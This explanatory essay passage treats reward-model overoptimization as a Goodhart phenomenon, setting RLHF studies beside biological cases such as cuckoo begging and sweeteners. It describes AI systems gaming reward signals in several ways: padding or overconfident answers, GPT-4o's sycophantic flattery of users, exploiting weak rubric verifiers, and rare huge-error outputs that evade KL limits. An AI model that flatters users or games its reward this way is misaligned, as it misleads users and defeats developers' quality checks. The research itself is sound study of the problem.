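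In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether five current reward models still have these faults, including the model that led a standard ranking at the time. To measure length bias, they took school mathematics problems and gave each model a wrong answer along with a correct one, which was either concise (171 words on average) or padded to 477 words. The oldest model chose the correct answer much more often when that answer was long. Several newer ones did the opposite, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and the correction seems to have gone too far. The rats that responded most to noises quieter than the rewarded one overshot in a similar way.

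All five reward models penalized expressions of uncertainty. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6 per cent on average. Among wrong answers, all five scored the confident version above the hesitant one, although the hesitant one would serve a reader better. Training against such a model rewards a policy for sounding certain whether or not it is right.

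Correcting one fault in a reward model can expose another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model against one of these reward models and subtracted points for every hundred tokens (word fragments) in an answer. The answers became shorter but also more confident, and the model answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly, although its score on a multiple-choice test did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift. The experiment used four random seeds per condition, but only one small policy and one reward model. The paper also reviews 30 published methods for correcting such biases and finds that none was reported with enough evidence to establish that it had removed a bias rather than moved it elsewhere. A reward model can pass every test on a fixed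 set of answers and still fail on the answers a policy writes after training against it.

### Agreement with the user

People also tend to like answers that agree with them, so a policy can raise its score by telling users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. The best-known case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started to release an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

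OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. Among other changes, the update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial, but together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations can increase sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

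OpenAI's automated evaluations before release generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. A small group of users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user data, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial had measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are closely related to the new training signal, so it was poorly suited to detecting that signal's errors.

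This case is evidence that a proxy drawn from real users can rise while quality falls, in a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It does not demonstrate the curve that Gao and colleagues measured, because nobody published scores at increasing levels of optimization, and OpenAI changed the mixture of proxies rather than just optimizing one harder. The explanation is also OpenAI's own, and outsiders cannot check it. The remedies the company announced included changes to its training methods and tests for sycophancy before each release.

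### Rubrics and automated judges

By 2026 many developers were replacing the reward model's score with a rubric, a list of criteria written for a particular prompt. A rubric for a medical question might require that the answer name a certain drug and warn about a side effect. A second language model, the verifier, checks whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of points the answer earns. This reward is easier to inspect than one number from a neural network, but a policy can still learn to exploit it.

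Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, as the verifier, and others used GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger and costs more to run. An independent panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but its judgements were not used in training. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of the medical criteria and 76 per cent of the scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed with it on 92 per cent of both.

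With the weak verifier, the training reward rose steeply, while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. Every 25 training steps, the researchers examined the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit. On the medical questions, the three panel members unanimously rejected 39 per cent of these credits at the first check and 65 per cent by the end. On the scientific questions, the share rose from 63 to 75 per cent. With the strong verifier, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not grow. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern as the smaller one, as in Gao's comparison of policy sizes.

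On HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians, the policy's score with the weak verifier again rose and then fell, peaking at step 200 and losing a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong verifier, it was still rising at the end. The weak verifier's own score could not show when to stop, because it was highest at the end of training. A better signal was the gap between how the policy writes when it can see the rubric and how it writes when it cannot, measured using the policy's own probabilities. This gap was always smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

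The verifiers wrongly credited more than 53,000 criteria. In a third of these cases, the rubric required two things and the answer supplied only one. In a fifth, the answer was merely on the right topic. The strong verifier made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, with nearly the same proportion of each type.

Some of the problem remained even with a better verifier, because the rubrics were incomplete. The panel compared the starting model's answers to medical questions with those of the model trained with the strong verifier. When the judges followed the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without a rubric, the same judges preferred the starting model on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

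Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this happened because it is easier to list what a good answer contains than all the ways an answer can go wrong. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9 per cent rewarded avoiding errors or undesirable content. As training went on, the answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, and the researchers ran each configuration only once.

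Later work has found related failures. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for cases in which a judge gives a high score to empty assurances or generic safety advice that lack the required content. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding some of the criteria during training. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that even in school mathematics, where answers are either right or wrong, reinforcement learning easily exploits language models that judge solutions without special training for the task. Ordinary wrong solutions with no hidden trick fooled these judges.

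### How well a synthetic gold reward represents people

Gao's experiment does not model the difference between the answer a rater marks and the answer the rater would want on reflection, which the researchers describe as its main limitation. For a riddle about holes and water, the winning answer among 30,000 samples described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it gave the correct answer, "A sponge". If the goal is to solve the riddle, the gold model is a flawed proxy too.

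The gold model and the reward models trained on its labels shared an architecture, so they may have shared some errors. Optimization that exploited a shared error would raise the gold score, and the measured curve would understate overoptimization. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by taking their gold and proxy models from different families, but they did not test their law with human preferences or by training a policy.

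In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained policies to different distances from the starting model and asked people to compare their summaries with reference ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse. Under the heaviest optimization, the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's choices. Yann Dubois and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in *AlpacaFarm* (2023), using people both to label the training data and to judge the results. When they replaced the people with a language model, the fall appeared only after they added noise to imitate the inconsistency of human raters. These studies are good evidence that the curve has the same shape when people are the judges, though its coefficients probably differ, since they change even from one reward model to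 another.

Current models can be good substitutes for human experts when judging a single criterion. The three models on Mahmoud's panel agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as experts agree with one another. Judging a whole answer is harder, and there the same models reversed their verdict depending on whether they had a rubric. A gold reward therefore depends on both the judge and the question the judge is asked.

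The same applies when the judges are people. In its trial before releasing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI in effect asked users whether they liked an answer, and many liked the sycophantic one. If an experiment had used their ratings as the gold reward, the update would have counted as an improvement, although OpenAI withdrew it within days.

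## What searches for high scores and what limits the search

During reinforcement learning, an algorithm keeps changing the policy in whatever direction raises the score. In the egg experiments, the researchers searched by making dummies, and they stopped once they had their answer. To compare the two failures, we need to know what produces new variants and keeps the successful ones, and what stops the process.

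Neither step requires anyone to intend the result. John and colleagues describe a 1902 campaign in which French officials in Hanoi paid for rat tails to reduce the number of rats. Tailless rats soon appeared in the streets, and some residents bred rats for the reward. Those residents knowingly exploited the scheme, but John and colleagues argue that the same thing happens when variants arise by mutation or random sampling, because selection on a proxy will sooner or later favour whatever raises it most efficiently, regardless of the effect on the goal.

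### Courting males, cuckoos and companies

When females choose mates by their ornaments, the males' evolution is the search for high scores. The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher proposed in the early twentieth century that this search can reinforce itself. If males inherit differences in tail length and females inherit differences in how strongly they prefer long tails, a female with a strong preference tends to mate with a long-tailed male, and their young tend to carry genes for both traits. If long-tailed males father more young, genes for the preference spread along with genes for long tails, and the stronger preference increases the advantage of a long tail.

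Russell Lande turned this argument into a mathematical model in 1981. In a simplified version, t is how far the average tail exceeds the best length for survival, and p is the average strength of the preference. The selection on tails is

S = a·p − c·t

where a measures the mating advantage and c the cost to survival. Each generation, t changes by ½G·S and p by ½B·S. G is the heritable variation in tail length, and B measures how closely the genes for tail and preference go together. The halves appear because only males carry the tail. After one generation, S has therefore changed by ½S(aB − cG).

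Let a = 1, c = 0.5 and G = 1. If B = 0.3, S shrinks by 10 per cent per generation, and the tail settles where its mating advantage balances its disadvantages. If B = 0.7, S grows by 10 per cent per generation, and both the tail and the preference run away. Theo Bakker reported in 1993 that male redness and female preference for red are genetically correlated in sticklebacks, with redder males tending to have daughters that prefer red more strongly. The model needs such a correlation, but finding one does not show that a runaway has occurred, since redness may also indicate good health.

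Fisher's process is an awkward fit for the scheme of proxy and goal. John and colleagues list sexual selection as a case in which a signal stands in for a mate's fitness. But while long-tailed males father more young than others, a female who chooses one has more grandchildren through her sons, even if the tail burdens them. Her preference then helps her reproduce because other females share it.

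The cuckoo chick is easier to interpret, because its success is plainly a loss to the birds that feed it. Rebecca Kilner, David Noble and Nicholas Davies showed in 1999 that reed warblers judge how much food to bring from two cues, the total area of open mouths in the nest and the rate of calling. A cuckoo needs about as much food as a whole brood of warblers but has only one mouth to show, so it compensates by calling very fast. In an earlier experiment, the same researchers put a single blackbird or thrush chick into warbler nests. The warblers brought it less food than they would bring a cuckoo of that size, until a loudspeaker beside the nest played cuckoo calls. The warblers are the evaluator here, and because they add up the two cues, an extreme value of one can make up for a low value of the other.

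Companies search deliberately for high scores. Michael Moss's *Salt Sugar Fat* (2013) describes how the consultant Howard Moskowitz developed a new flavour of Dr Pepper by preparing 61 versions and collecting 3,904 tastings in four American cities. Liking usually rises with sugar up to what food developers call the bliss point and then falls, so this kind of search ends at a peak in the tasters' own response. But tasters who take a few sips rate the drink before the gut has had time to respond, so their rating is a quick judgement, like that of a rater who skims two answers.

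Reinforcement learning resembles breeding in that it makes high-scoring responses more likely without any information about why they scored well. Unlike a breeder, it changes millions or billions of weights at once based on each batch.

| Case | Source of new variants | What favours the high scorers | Change in the evaluator during the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy eggs | The experimenter | Nothing, since the experimenter only records the choice | None, apart from the bird's own learning |
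| Male ornaments | Mutation and recombination | Females' choice of mates | The preference evolves with the ornament |
| Cuckoo begging | Mutation and recombination | Food from the hosts | Hosts may evolve resistance |
| Sweets and feeds | Product developers and ranking systems | Sales or engagement | Customers learn from experience |
| Reward-model training | Sampling from the policy | Best-of-n or reinforcement learning | None, unless developers retrain the reward model |

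### The same procedure applied to neurons

Activation maximization, a method of finding the input that most excites a chosen unit of a network, works at least in part on both artificial networks and brains. Starting from a random image, a computer calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activity, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases that activity, and repeats this many times. The calculation requires complete knowledge of the network, which nobody has for a brain. Neuroscientists therefore train an artificial network to predict the responses of real neurons and optimize images against that network.

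This arrangement resembles an overoptimization experiment. The network is a proxy fitted to a limited set of recordings, and the real neuron's firing rate corresponds to the gold reward. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used the method on V4, a middle stage of the visual system, in macaque monkeys. According to *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, three monkeys saw 640 grey-scale pictures of objects such as boats, chairs and faces, each on an unrelated background. The experimenters showed every picture at least 31 times and counted the spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after it appeared. They then built a predictive model of each recording site and synthesized images that the model predicted would excite it strongly. When the monkeys saw those images, the targeted sites fired above their naturally occurring levels.

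Edgar Walker and colleagues published a similar experiment on mice in the same year. They recorded from neurons in the primary visual cortex, trained a network on the responses, used it to synthesize the most exciting image for each neuron, and showed that image to the same animal. The optimized images excited the neurons more than images built from a standard, simpler model did. Many contained corners or checkerboard patterns that were not expected from textbook descriptions of these neurons.

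The images used in these recordings are the closest thing in neuroscience to a laboratory-made supernormal stimulus. An algorithm chose what to exaggerate, which is an advance on the egg experiments, where an experimenter had to guess that size or contrast would matter. But the recordings measured only how neurons fired while animals looked at the images, and nobody tested whether the images changed what an animal preferred or did.

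In the later mouse study *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, researchers synthesized the best image for each neuron and a varied set of images that also excited it strongly. For comparison, they altered the best image in random directions, keeping each altered version closer to the best image, pixel by pixel, than any image in the varied set was. The neurons responded to the randomly altered images only 55 per cent as strongly as to the varied set. Strong responses therefore lie along particular directions that an optimizer can follow but chance variation may miss.

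Researchers can also search without a predictive network. In the experiments of *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, electrodes in macaque visual cortex measured a site's firing rate for each picture, and an algorithm used those rates as scores to propose the next batch. This search uses the real evaluator, as Moskowitz's tastings did, so it cannot exploit a predictive model's errors. It is slower because the monkey has to look at every candidate. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* instead ranks more than a million naturalistic images by the activity a model predicts, alongside images made by gradient ascent. Choosing the top image from a million is best-of-n selection with about 12.8 nats of optimization.

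Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied activation maximization to TRIBE v2, a model of the whole human cortex. The model predicts the brain-scan signal at about 20,000 points from a video network's features. They optimized still images for seven visual regions, rewarding predicted activity in the target region and penalizing the average everywhere else. For the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects, this produced images with recognizable eyes, noses and mouths. The best image had a predicted response of 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face, 0.039 for a line drawing and −0.020 for random noise.

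The optimized image scored about four times as high as the photograph, but this is a model's prediction, and nobody was shown the image in a scanner. It may excite the real face area strongly, as the V4 images excited real neurons, or it may exploit errors in the model. The comparison also rests on a single photograph. The ratio depends on the baseline because the model measures activity relative to an average of zero. With the response to noise as the baseline, the optimized image scores 3.6 times as high as the photograph.

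Across repeated runs of the experiment, the image with the highest predicted activity was not clearly the most face-like, a small example of a proxy diverging from its goal inside the model. When the optimizer could also vary colour, the score barely rose, from 0.339 to 0.343, but the image acquired a fine pink and teal texture unrelated to faces. Bladon and Bent recommend choosing representative images by eye instead of by score. Restricting the search to coarse grey images gave them a more meaningful result with almost the same score, so limiting what an optimizer can vary can matter as much as limiting how long it runs.

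### Fullness as a limit

A hungry person who finds a very sweet food eventually stops eating it. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, explain this by defining the reward for eating something as the reduction in *drive* it brings. Drive measures how far the body's current internal state is from its set point, or ideal state.

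Suppose a single number H describes the body's store of energy, with a set point of 10. In one simple version of the model, the drive is (10 − H)² and the reward is the reduction in drive. A person at H = 4 has a drive of 36. Eating 6 units brings H to 10 and the drive to 0, so the reward is 36. Eating 6 more brings H to 16 and the drive back to 36, so the reward is −36. For a meal of k units starting from H = 4, the reward is 12k − k², which is largest at k = 6.

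One drive can combine several needs. A version of the model that keeps the squared form for a single need gives a drive of √(x⁴ + y⁴) when two needs fall short by x and y. If the person above is also 6 units short of water, the drive is 50.9. Eating the first meal lowers it to 36, for a reward of only 14.9, because thirst reduces the value of food. An animal with many needs therefore has reason to stop pursuing any one of them before it is fully satisfied.

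This kind of reward also responds differently to optimization pressure. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, as long as an animal discounts future rewards, the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps its body closest to its set point. So if its reward signal is accurate, an animal that gets better at seeking reward also gets better at staying healthy.

A reward model has no built-in set point or satiety. Its score depends only on the prompt and the response, so the thousandth flattering answer scores as well as the first. The score may peak at a moderate answer length, but only if the raters' choices in the training data favored that length.

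The biological limit is weaker when the reward signal is inaccurate. Food takes time to digest, so the brain has to estimate its effect from taste and smell. In the model, the estimate determines the reward and the actual content determines the change in H. If a drink tastes as if it contained 6 units but contains none, as with an artificial sweetener, the first glass gives a reward of 36 but H stays at 4. The next glass therefore gives 36 as well, and the person gets no closer to the point where the drink stops being rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin explain animals' liking for saccharin in this way.

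An experiment on thirst supports the separation of the two signals. Researchers trained thirsty animals to peck a key for water and then offered them a second key. Animals that received the water in their mouths quickly learned to use the new key, but those that received it through a stomach tube did not, although it relieved their thirst just as much. In a related test, animals stopped responding after the same total amount of water by either route, so the mouth supplied the reward while the rest of the body determined when to stop.

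Learning can restore part of the limit. Keramati and Gutkin allow the estimate to change with experience, and the mice that switched from sweetener to sugar within two days behaved as if their estimates had changed. The body also still registers the energy in a person's other food, which may be why sweetener users in the randomized trials weighed no more than others.

Keramati and Gutkin model overeating by adding a bonus T that does not depend on need to the reward for very palatable food. If the person eats one unit at a time, the reward for the next unit is 19 − 2H + T, where H is the internal state. With no bonus, eating stops at the set point, H = 10. With T = 4, it still stops, but at H = 12, because each unit beyond the set point carries a larger penalty than the one before while the bonus stays the same. In their simulation, the internal state also settled above the set point.

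Keramati and Gutkin assumed T so that their model would reproduce overeating, though they cite research linking palatable food to opioid signals in the brain. T fits Hall's first trial poorly, since participants ate more of the ultra-processed food without rating it as more pleasant. Other parts of the theory have some support from *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, which applies the theory to dopamine signals that depend on whether an animal lacks salt.

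Some rewards bypass the set point almost entirely. John and colleagues note that addictive drugs interfere with dopamine signalling directly, so they raise the brain's estimate of value without meeting any need. The brain then becomes less sensitive to dopamine, but instead of limiting use, this leads users to take larger doses and makes other activities less rewarding. Social media feeds may be an intermediate case, because boredom and tiredness can end a session but the body doesn't track how many posts a person has read.

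### The cost of signals and the evolution of receivers

Fullness limits the individual who responds, but other limits act on the animal that produces the signal. Male túngara frogs of Central America attract females with a whine, to which they can add short notes called chucks. Females prefer calls with chucks, but so do the bats that eat the frogs. In 2011 Karin Akre and colleagues found another limit on adding chucks. Females and bats both compared calls by the ratio between their numbers of chucks, so going from one chuck to two made a large difference and going from five to six a small one. Each additional chuck has some downside for the male and benefits him less than the one before.

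Begging can also harm the chick. Kilner found that canary chicks that had to beg for longer grew more slowly, and David Haskell found that recorded begging calls attracted predators to artificial nests on the ground. A chick that takes more than its share also harms siblings that carry many of the same genes. This last limit does not apply to a common cuckoo, which is unrelated to its hosts and has usually thrown their eggs out of the nest.

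Training imposes few comparable penalties on a policy. A padded answer uses more computing time, but this lowers the policy's reward only if developers subtract a penalty for it. Such a penalty can also push the policy towards a different fault, as Lamparth and colleagues found when they penalized length.

Receivers can evolve too, and John and colleagues expect a proxy to diverge less from its goal when selection also acts on those who rely on it. Male nursery-web spiders court females with prey wrapped in silk, and some wrap a worthless item such as an empty husk. Maria Albo and colleagues reported in 2011 that these males mated as often as males that gave prey, but the females ended the mating sooner and so received less sperm. The wrapping still works as a proxy for food, and the female's second check, on the contents, limits what a cheating male can gain. John and colleagues also point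 out that some signals cannot diverge from their goal because the same physical cause produces both.

The superb fairy-wren, an Australian host of cuckoos, has evolved a defence that reed warblers lack. Naomi Langmore, Sarah Hunt and Kilner found in 2003 that the wrens abandoned about 40 per cent of nests containing a chick of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, their most common parasite, and all nests containing a chick of the rarer shining bronze-cuckoo. One cue they used was the presence of a single chick in the nest. This proxy is imperfect, because wrens sometimes abandoned a lone chick of their own.

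Arnon Lotem argued in 1993 that learning to recognize chicks could be worse for a host than having no defence against cuckoo chicks. A bird that learned what its young look like from its first brood would do well if that brood were its own, but if the first chick it raised were a cuckoo, it would reject its own young for the rest of its life. Hosts may therefore still accept cuckoo chicks, even where cuckoos have long been common, because learning to recognize their own is riskier than being deceived.

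A reward model faces no selection during a training run. Its weights stay fixed while the policy changes, so the policy can return to the same error in every batch. Between runs, developers can collect new comparisons and train a new reward model, and the policy then has to find new errors. During a run, they rely on restricting the policy or making the reward model harder to exploit.

### When a KL limit is not enough

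The usual restriction is a penalty or cap on KL divergence from the starting policy. Aouad and colleagues describe a preset KL budget as the consensus recipe. The method assumes that the reward model is accurate near the starting policy. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that developers generally do not collect the reward model's training comparisons from that policy. A policy can therefore stay close to its starting point and still write answers outside the reward model's calibration range.

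Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the limit can fail even in principle. They write the score of a response as U = V + X, where V is its true value and X is the reward model's error. The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, the probability of an extreme value shrinks at least exponentially as the value grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution it shrinks more slowly, as with financial returns, where one day's gain or loss can exceed that of months of ordinary trading.

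If the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can obtain an enormous average score with almost no divergence by behaving like the starting policy nearly all of the time and occasionally writing a response with a huge error. For example, suppose that the starting policy writes a response with an error of t with probability 1/t³, and that training raises this probability to 1/t. The average score then rises by about 1 however large t is, while the divergence approaches zero as t grows.

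| Error t of the rare response | Probability before training | Probability after training | Rise in average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.082 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.0017 |

The divergence approaches zero while the rise in score stays the same. In the last row, making the rare response ten times as frequent would raise the average score by 10 with a divergence of only 0.02 nats. The answers don't improve, because almost all of them come from the old distribution and the rest score well only by mistake. If the rewards instead followed a light-tailed exponential distribution with a mean of 1, no policy could raise the average by 1 with a divergence of less than about 0.31 nats.

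Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes the answers better without bound. The same division appears when selection uses a threshold, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's account.

Assuming that the reward model's errors are independent of true value is a strong assumption. In one of their examples, true value follows a normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only on middling responses, those within one standard deviation of the average. The errors are light-tailed and average zero, but as the threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted responses falls back to the overall average, because middling responses whose errors raise their scores outnumber the excellent ones.

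Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies in practice on two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model looked approximately normal, as did the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. The larger model's scores for random strings were harder to classify. Kwa and colleagues then searched for high-scoring strings by changing tokens step by step, which amounts to activation maximization for text. The best string scored about 2.2, against an average of 0.3 for normal responses, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced this string 1 per cent of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average score. With the same divergence, best-of-n could choose the best of about 1.7 million responses.

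This suggests that the heavy-tailed failure is not what makes current policies worse. But light-tailed, independent errors should not produce the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and quality are not independent, so whatever earns an undeserved score also tends to make an answer worse. Padding and flattery would both fit this explanation. However, Kwa and colleagues tested only two models and could search only a tiny part of all possible strings. They also note that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

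Capping each reward would prevent the heavy-tailed failure, but it would also ignore real differences between very good responses. The failure could still happen if developers instead stopped rewarding the policy once its average score was high enough, because the policy could reach that average through a few huge reward errors and remain ordinary otherwise. A gull chick's response to each object is also capped, because the chick can peck only so fast.

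Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan proposed in *Correlated Proxies* (2025) replacing the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared change in relative probability. In the table above, this measure grows from about 100 to about 10,000 while the KL divergence falls toward zero. In general, the average score cannot rise by more than the standard deviation of the starting policy's scores multiplied by the square root of the chi-squared divergence. This limit gives no guarantee when the tails are so heavy that the standard deviation is infinite. Laidlaw and colleagues reported that their penalty reduced reward hacking more than the KL penalty did in four settings, including RLHF.

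### Several reward models instead of one

A KL limit leaves the reward model's errors in place. Developers can try to cancel some of them by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and combining their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares taking the mean score, taking the lowest score, and subtracting from the mean a penalty that grows with the models' disagreement, measured by the variance of their scores.

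Suppose five reward models give one answer scores of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.8, and all five give another answer 1.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 1.8, because one model overrates it. Its lowest score is only 0.9, and its mean minus half its variance of 2.26 is 0.67. The second answer gets 1.5 on both measures, so it ranks higher under both cautious methods.

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao's experiment, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of up to 1.3 billion. They also reversed 25 per cent of the gold model's labels, because human raters often disagree about that much. The five members of each ensemble learned from the same data and differed only in random details of training. With best-of-n up to 12,500 samples, or 8.4 nats, neither cautious method led to overoptimization, but using the mean did when labels were noisy. The final gold score with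 noisy labels was up to about 75 per cent higher than with a single reward model.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious methods reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it until the researchers added a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered final quality. Combining ensembles with a KL penalty therefore worked better than using either alone.

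Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, used human preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion, that a reward model's accuracy on familiar data was a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. They pretrained the same language model five times with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each copy. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. In a summarization task, models of the largest size averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two reward models from different copies picked different winners among 16 responses more than half the time, and they disagreed more as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point.

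Ensembles built from different copies resisted overoptimization better than ensembles whose members shared a copy, and both did better than single models. Neither kind stopped the policy from exploiting errors that all the members shared. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused stock answer formats. Coste's experiment reversed labels at random, so the errors favoured no particular kind of answer. Real raters have consistent habits, which every model trained on their choices can learn. An eater's second signal, from the gut, is less prone to shared errors, because a food that misleads taste does not automatically mislead the gut.

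Later research has mostly tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need or to make their members more varied. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaced three separate reward models with one network with three outputs. In a test with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy, this reached about the same gold score as the full ensemble, while the gold score under ordinary training rose and then fell, as usual. *UMM-RM* (2025) proposes a mixture of experts, a network that combines several specialized parts, and reviews similar designs. It notes that a single reward model can still inherit systematic biases and that many mixture designs are slower to run. If all the parts of such a network learn from the same comparisons, they will all learn any preference the raters have for confident or flattering answers.

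## Whether both are the same Goodhart phenomenon

John and colleagues make the fullest argument that the two failures share a mechanism, in a theory they call *proxy failure*. They divide every case into a regulator, agents, a goal and a proxy. The regulator pursues the goal by giving feedback, and it may be a government, a market, a peahen or a brain circuit. The feedback acts on the agents, which may be people who respond to incentives or passive things that the regulator selects or strengthens. The proxy is a property of the agents that determines the feedback.

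They apply this scheme to more than twenty cases, four of which appear below with the rat bounty in Hanoi. The last row extends the scheme to reward models, which they do not discuss. They leave a full analysis of AI to others.

| Case | Regulator | Goal | Agents | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat bounty | Colonial government | Fewer rats | Residents | Tails delivered |
| Diet | The organism | Nutrition and health | The brain's representations of foods | Sweet or salty taste |
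| Addiction | The organism | Learning | Representations of plans and habits | Bursts of dopamine |
| Sexual selection | The choosing sex | A fit mate | The displaying sex | An ornament or other signal |
| AI training | The AI's architecture | Ethical success | Possible strategies | The objective function |
| *Reward-model training* | *The developer* | *Raters' considered judgement* | *Possible responses* | *The reward-model score* |

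The diet row is the least intuitive because its agents are the brain's representations of foods, rather than the foods themselves. These representations compete to influence what a person does next, and a sweet taste strengthens the ones that led to it.

John and colleagues expect a pressure towards failure wherever two conditions hold. The first is that feedback depends on the proxy and has consequences for the agents, which pushes the proxy up. The second is that many causal routes lead to the proxy and some bypass the goal. The easiest route often does, as in Hanoi. A confectioner can make a product sweeter with fruit, which also adds fibre and vitamins, or with refined sugar, which adds neither. A language model can raise its score by writing a better answer or a longer one.

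The theory also explains why regulators do not drop the proxy and pursue the goal directly. They often cannot observe the goal, cannot foresee every consequence of what the agents do, and must rank their options to choose among them, which requires something like a single number. For example, a gull cannot see which egg will hatch, and a developer cannot read every answer. The Bradley–Terry formula reduces each answer to a single score.

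So far, this theory offers a common vocabulary and a plausible hypothesis. Its main evidence is the variety of its examples, which John and colleagues selected because they fit. They concede that nobody has rigorously tested their claim that proxy and goal are less likely to coincide in a more complex system. They also say that each existing formal model belongs to a single discipline, and that it is unclear what a formal model of the shared mechanism would look like.

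### Objections from biology and psychology

The journal printed the article with twenty commentaries. One denies that runaway sexual selection and competition between newborn marsupials, two of the biological examples, are failures.

Some marsupial mothers give birth to more young than they have teats. In 1920 Carl Hartman saw 18 newborn opossums reach a pouch with 13 teats. John and colleagues treat the race to the teats as the mother's test of her young's quality. The young can pass it by growing strong forearms at the expense of the rest of the body, so speed may stop indicating health. But an opossum that fails to reach a teat dies, however healthy it is, so speed is arguably part of what makes it fit.

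Runaway selection raises a similar doubt, because a female who prefers long tails can gain grandchildren through her attractive sons. John and colleagues reply, in effect, that an ornament has failed as a signal of a male's condition once it no longer indicates that condition. Both claims can be true because they concern different goals. The population's survival is a third consideration, and John and colleagues cite the ornithologist Richard Prum's suggestion that extreme ornaments may raise a species' risk of extinction.

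The commentary offers warning colours as a better example. Wasps' stripes warn birds off, and harmless hoverflies have evolved similar stripes, which protect them only because birds already avoid the pattern. This mimicry is therefore much closer to a rat catcher's trick than a long tail is.

The psychologist Bruce Burns raised a more general difficulty in *Proxies, heuristics, and goal alignment*. People often replace a hard question with an easy one, such as when they judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Burns also describes a rule for treating heart attack patients that uses at most three yes-or-no questions, about heart rhythm, age and blood pressure. Such rules of thumb fit the scheme of regulator, goal, agent and proxy, and they sometimes give the wrong answer, but feedback does not cause these errors. Burns suggests that this is because the regulator and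 the agent have the same goal.

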